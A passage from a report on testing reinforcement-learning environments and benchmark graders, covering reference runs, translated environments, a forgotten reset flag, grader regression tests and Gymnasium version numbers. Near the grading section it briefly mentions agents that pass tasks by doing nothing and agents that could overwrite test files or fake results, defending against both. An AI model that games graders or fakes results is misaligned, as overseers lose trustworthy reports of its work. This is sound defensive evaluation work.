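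ToyBox is a separate program from the original Atari software, so testing it can't reveal bugs in the originals. Foley and colleagues considered it nearly impossible to reproduce the originals bug for bug, because so much of their behaviour depends on the console's hardware. Researchers therefore can't assume ToyBox scores are comparable with scores on the original games.

### Stored runs

To create a reference run, developers save a seed, a list of actions, and every observation and reward that followed. After each code change, they replay the actions with the same seed and compare the results with the saved ones. This catches any change that affects the recorded steps, even if nobody knows the correct values. But because nobody checks the saved values for correctness, they can include the effects of bugs present during the recording. If a developer later fixes such a bug, the test fails,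 and the developer has to decide whether the new values or the saved ones are wrong.

Gou and Lu used a strict form of this test to check their own software. They trained agents with the environment inside the training program and then with it connected through their new link, and required the final network weights to be identical. The weights matched in all nine pairs.

Exact comparison is harder when small differences grow. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael compared 350 pairs of software releases across 11 environments. All 275 pairs for the simpler tasks matched exactly. In one physics task, where a cart balances two linked poles, 13 pairs ended up far apart. But their first steps differed by at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the gap grew tenfold every 32 steps. At that rate, a rounding difference reaches 1 after about 500 steps. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael therefore compared only the first step in this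 task, and found no evidence that the physics had changed in any of the 350 pairs.

### Translated and generated environments

Researchers often rewrite slow environments to make training faster. The original is then the reference, and both versions should respond identically to the same actions. Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026), in *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, had coding agents translate or create five environments, including a Pokémon battle simulator with more than 100,000 lines of code. They tested the results at four levels:

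1. Each component has the properties it should have.
2. Components work together correctly.
3. Full episodes match the original step by step, with the same seeds and actions.
4. Agents trained in one version score about the same in the other.

In the Pokémon simulator, the first level of tests caught 68% of the bugs found by the first three levels, the second caught 24% and the third caught 8%. The faster tests ran first, so these figures don't show how many bugs the full-episode comparison would have caught on its own.

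In a separate experiment with the simulated runner HalfCheetah, the coding agent had only full-episode tests and failed to produce a working translation in 42 rounds. The tests showed that the episodes were wrong, but the agent couldn't trace the problem to, for example, a force with the wrong sign. With all the tests, it succeeded in five rounds. The failed attempt cost $0.17 and the successful one $0.82. Each setup was run only once, and for the simple game *Pong*, full-episode tests were enough.

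Complete translations cost between $0.05 and about $6 in language model fees, although people still had to design the tests. In a later count, 508 of 518 tests passed. Karten and colleagues attribute five of the failures to rounding or small samples but don't explain the other five, all in the Pokémon simulator.

Their evidence for HalfCheetah is also weaker than they report. They count scores in the two versions as equivalent if a statistical test shows the difference is below 100 points. Agents trained in the translation averaged 1,026 there and 1,133 in the original. That difference of 107 can't pass the test, but they report that it did. They acknowledge that a stronger agent may reach situations where the two versions differ, so developers should repeat the fourth test as agents improve.

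When coding agents invent new tasks, there is no original to compare them with. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) generated 914 candidate tasks in machine-learning research and discarded 359 (39.3%) because repeated repairs did not produce a working environment. That percentage measures how often the generator failed, not how many of the remaining 555 tasks have errors. GPT-5 found no valid solution to 72 of the 555 in up to 256 attempts per task. Those 72 may be very hard or broken, and a known-good solution to each would show which.

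Other projects check more than whether the code runs. *AutoEnv* (2025) tests whether an agent can reach the goal and whether rewards depend on skill. *Terminal-World* (2026) generates command-line tasks and has a second agent write small programs to check that the software and services are there, rather than relying on setup commands to report success.

### Which tests catch the forgotten flag

In the corridor task, the reset code forgets to clear the "goal reached" flag, so every episode after the first success also counts as a success. Most of the tests above can miss this:

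| Test | Finds the bug? |
|---|---|
| Gymnasium's interface check | No, because it doesn't play long enough to reach the door |
| Same seed in two new copies | No, because both make the same mistake |
| Same seed before and after a success | Yes, if the test compares the flag |
| Do-nothing policy in a new copy | No, it scores zero as expected |
| Do-nothing policy after a success | Yes, it scores 100% |
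| Known-good policy | No, it succeeds anyway |
| Random policy | Only if it reaches the door |
| Stored reference run | Only if the recording is older than the bug and includes a failure after a success |
| Comparison with a rewritten version | Only if that version clears the flag and the test reuses one copy |
| Step ledger | No, because both sides record the same wrong result |

The quickest reliable test takes two episodes. The tester runs a known-good policy to the door, resets the environment and then runs a policy that does nothing. A random policy is a poor substitute for the known-good one. If it reaches the door once in 1,000 episodes, a 100-episode test has only about a 10% chance of including a success, and the bug has no effect without one. If the state is editable, as in ToyBox, the tester can set the flag to true, call the reset code and read the flag without playing an episode.

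Lunar Lander had a similar bug. Before version 3, its reset code kept the random number that determines the wind, so consecutive episodes were not independent. The wind is off by default, so this affected only runs that turned it on. The reset code also failed to remove the old simulated world completely, which made the game's behaviour unpredictable even with a fixed seed. A same-seed test in a copy of the environment that has already run episodes is designed to catch that kind of fault.

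### Testing a grader

A grader's regression tests need both correct and incorrect solutions. One correct solution per task is a minimum, but it can't show whether the grader accepts other correct ones. CORE-Bench's grader would have accepted the reference answer but rejected the same number rounded to two decimals. Testers should therefore include correct answers with different rounding, formats and methods.

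Testing a grader on a short list of examples can miss a high error rate. If a grader wrongly rejects a share r of correct answers, it accepts n independent ones in a row with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. A grader that accepts ten out of ten correct answers could therefore still have a rejection rate of up to 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Accepting 60 out of 60 lowers that limit to about 5%.

Known-wrong submissions should resemble real mistakes and known tricks, such as an answer in the right format with the wrong value, or a GPU kernel that writes nothing. The simplest is an empty submission, which would have exposed the τ-bench tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing. It requires no language model, so developers can easily run it on every task.

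Some task generators now include related checks. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes Endless Terminals, which keeps a generated task only after checking both its starting state and its completion test. Running the completion test on the untouched starting state, like grading an empty submission, catches tasks that are already complete and so can't measure anything. *Terminal-World* has the agent that wrote a faulty grader repair it.

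A grader that judges every example correctly is still unsafe if the tested agent can change it. The grader should run in a separate environment, after the agent has stopped, with its own copy of the tests. A scripted submission that tries to overwrite the test files or fake the results can check this separation. It is best to build the separation in from the start, since BenchJack's automatic patches often left another way to get around them.

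These tests don't show whether the grader runs on a given episode. HAL's grader, for example, left about half of the Generalist's airline episodes unscored. If HAL had published each score with the share of episodes it covered, readers could have seen that the Generalist's scores were not comparable with Tool-Calling's.

### Version numbers

When a test exposes a bug, scores from before and after the fix may not be comparable. In the pursuit game, for example, swapping two lines of code raised the average reward of newly trained agents by up to 22%. Someone who compared a new method tested on the corrected game with an old method tested on the original could mistake the effect of the fix for an improvement in the method.

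Gymnasium therefore puts a version number in each environment's name, such as Ant-v5 for a simulated four-legged robot. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* traces the physics tasks back to version 0 in 2016. Version 1 soon corrected several configuration errors. Version 5 fixed, among other things, a bonus for staying healthy that unhealthy robots also received, and a contact-force penalty that was always zero. It also corrected a robot whose left foot had about twice as much friction as its right.

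A small bug in the reward can still affect learning. In Ant, the bonus is 1 point per step, so if an episode ends when the robot falls, the faulty bonus adds only one undeserved point per fall. Even so, according to the announcement, agents learn faster without it.

An environment's version number doesn't specify which version of the underlying software it runs on. A user reported on GitHub that with version 2.0 of the MuJoCo physics engine, 84 of the 111 numbers an Ant agent observes, the contact forces, were always zero. The environment was still called Ant-v2 or Ant-v3, so two papers could report scores for the same version even though their agents had received different information. The Farama Foundation now warns users about this and recommends an older version of the library that connects the environment to MuJoCo for anyone who needs the contact forces.

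Developers can also misjudge the effect of their own changes. In a 2022 discussion reposted by Lightrun, a Gymnasium maintainer withdrew a claim that including contact forces in the observations made agents perform worse. The reward had included the contact penalty in only some of the compared runs, which changed the return by itself.

Maintainers sometimes leave known bugs in place. Lunar Lander's documentation, for example, mentions that the side thrusters move when the craft tilts and that the observations use inconsistent units. Leaving such faults alone keeps scores comparable, and people who read the documentation are less likely to be misled. This is reasonable if researchers only want to compare learning methods, but a poor choice if they want to draw conclusions about landing spacecraft.

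After a fix that affects results, the safest way to compare methods is to rerun the old ones in the new version, as McLean and colleagues did for Meta-World.

Keeping old versions available lets others check earlier results. Gymnasium's maintainers kept versions 2 and 3 of the physics tasks, but those versions depend on mujoco-py, a library that nobody maintains any more. Reproducing the old scores requires installing mujoco-py and an equally old version of the physics engine.
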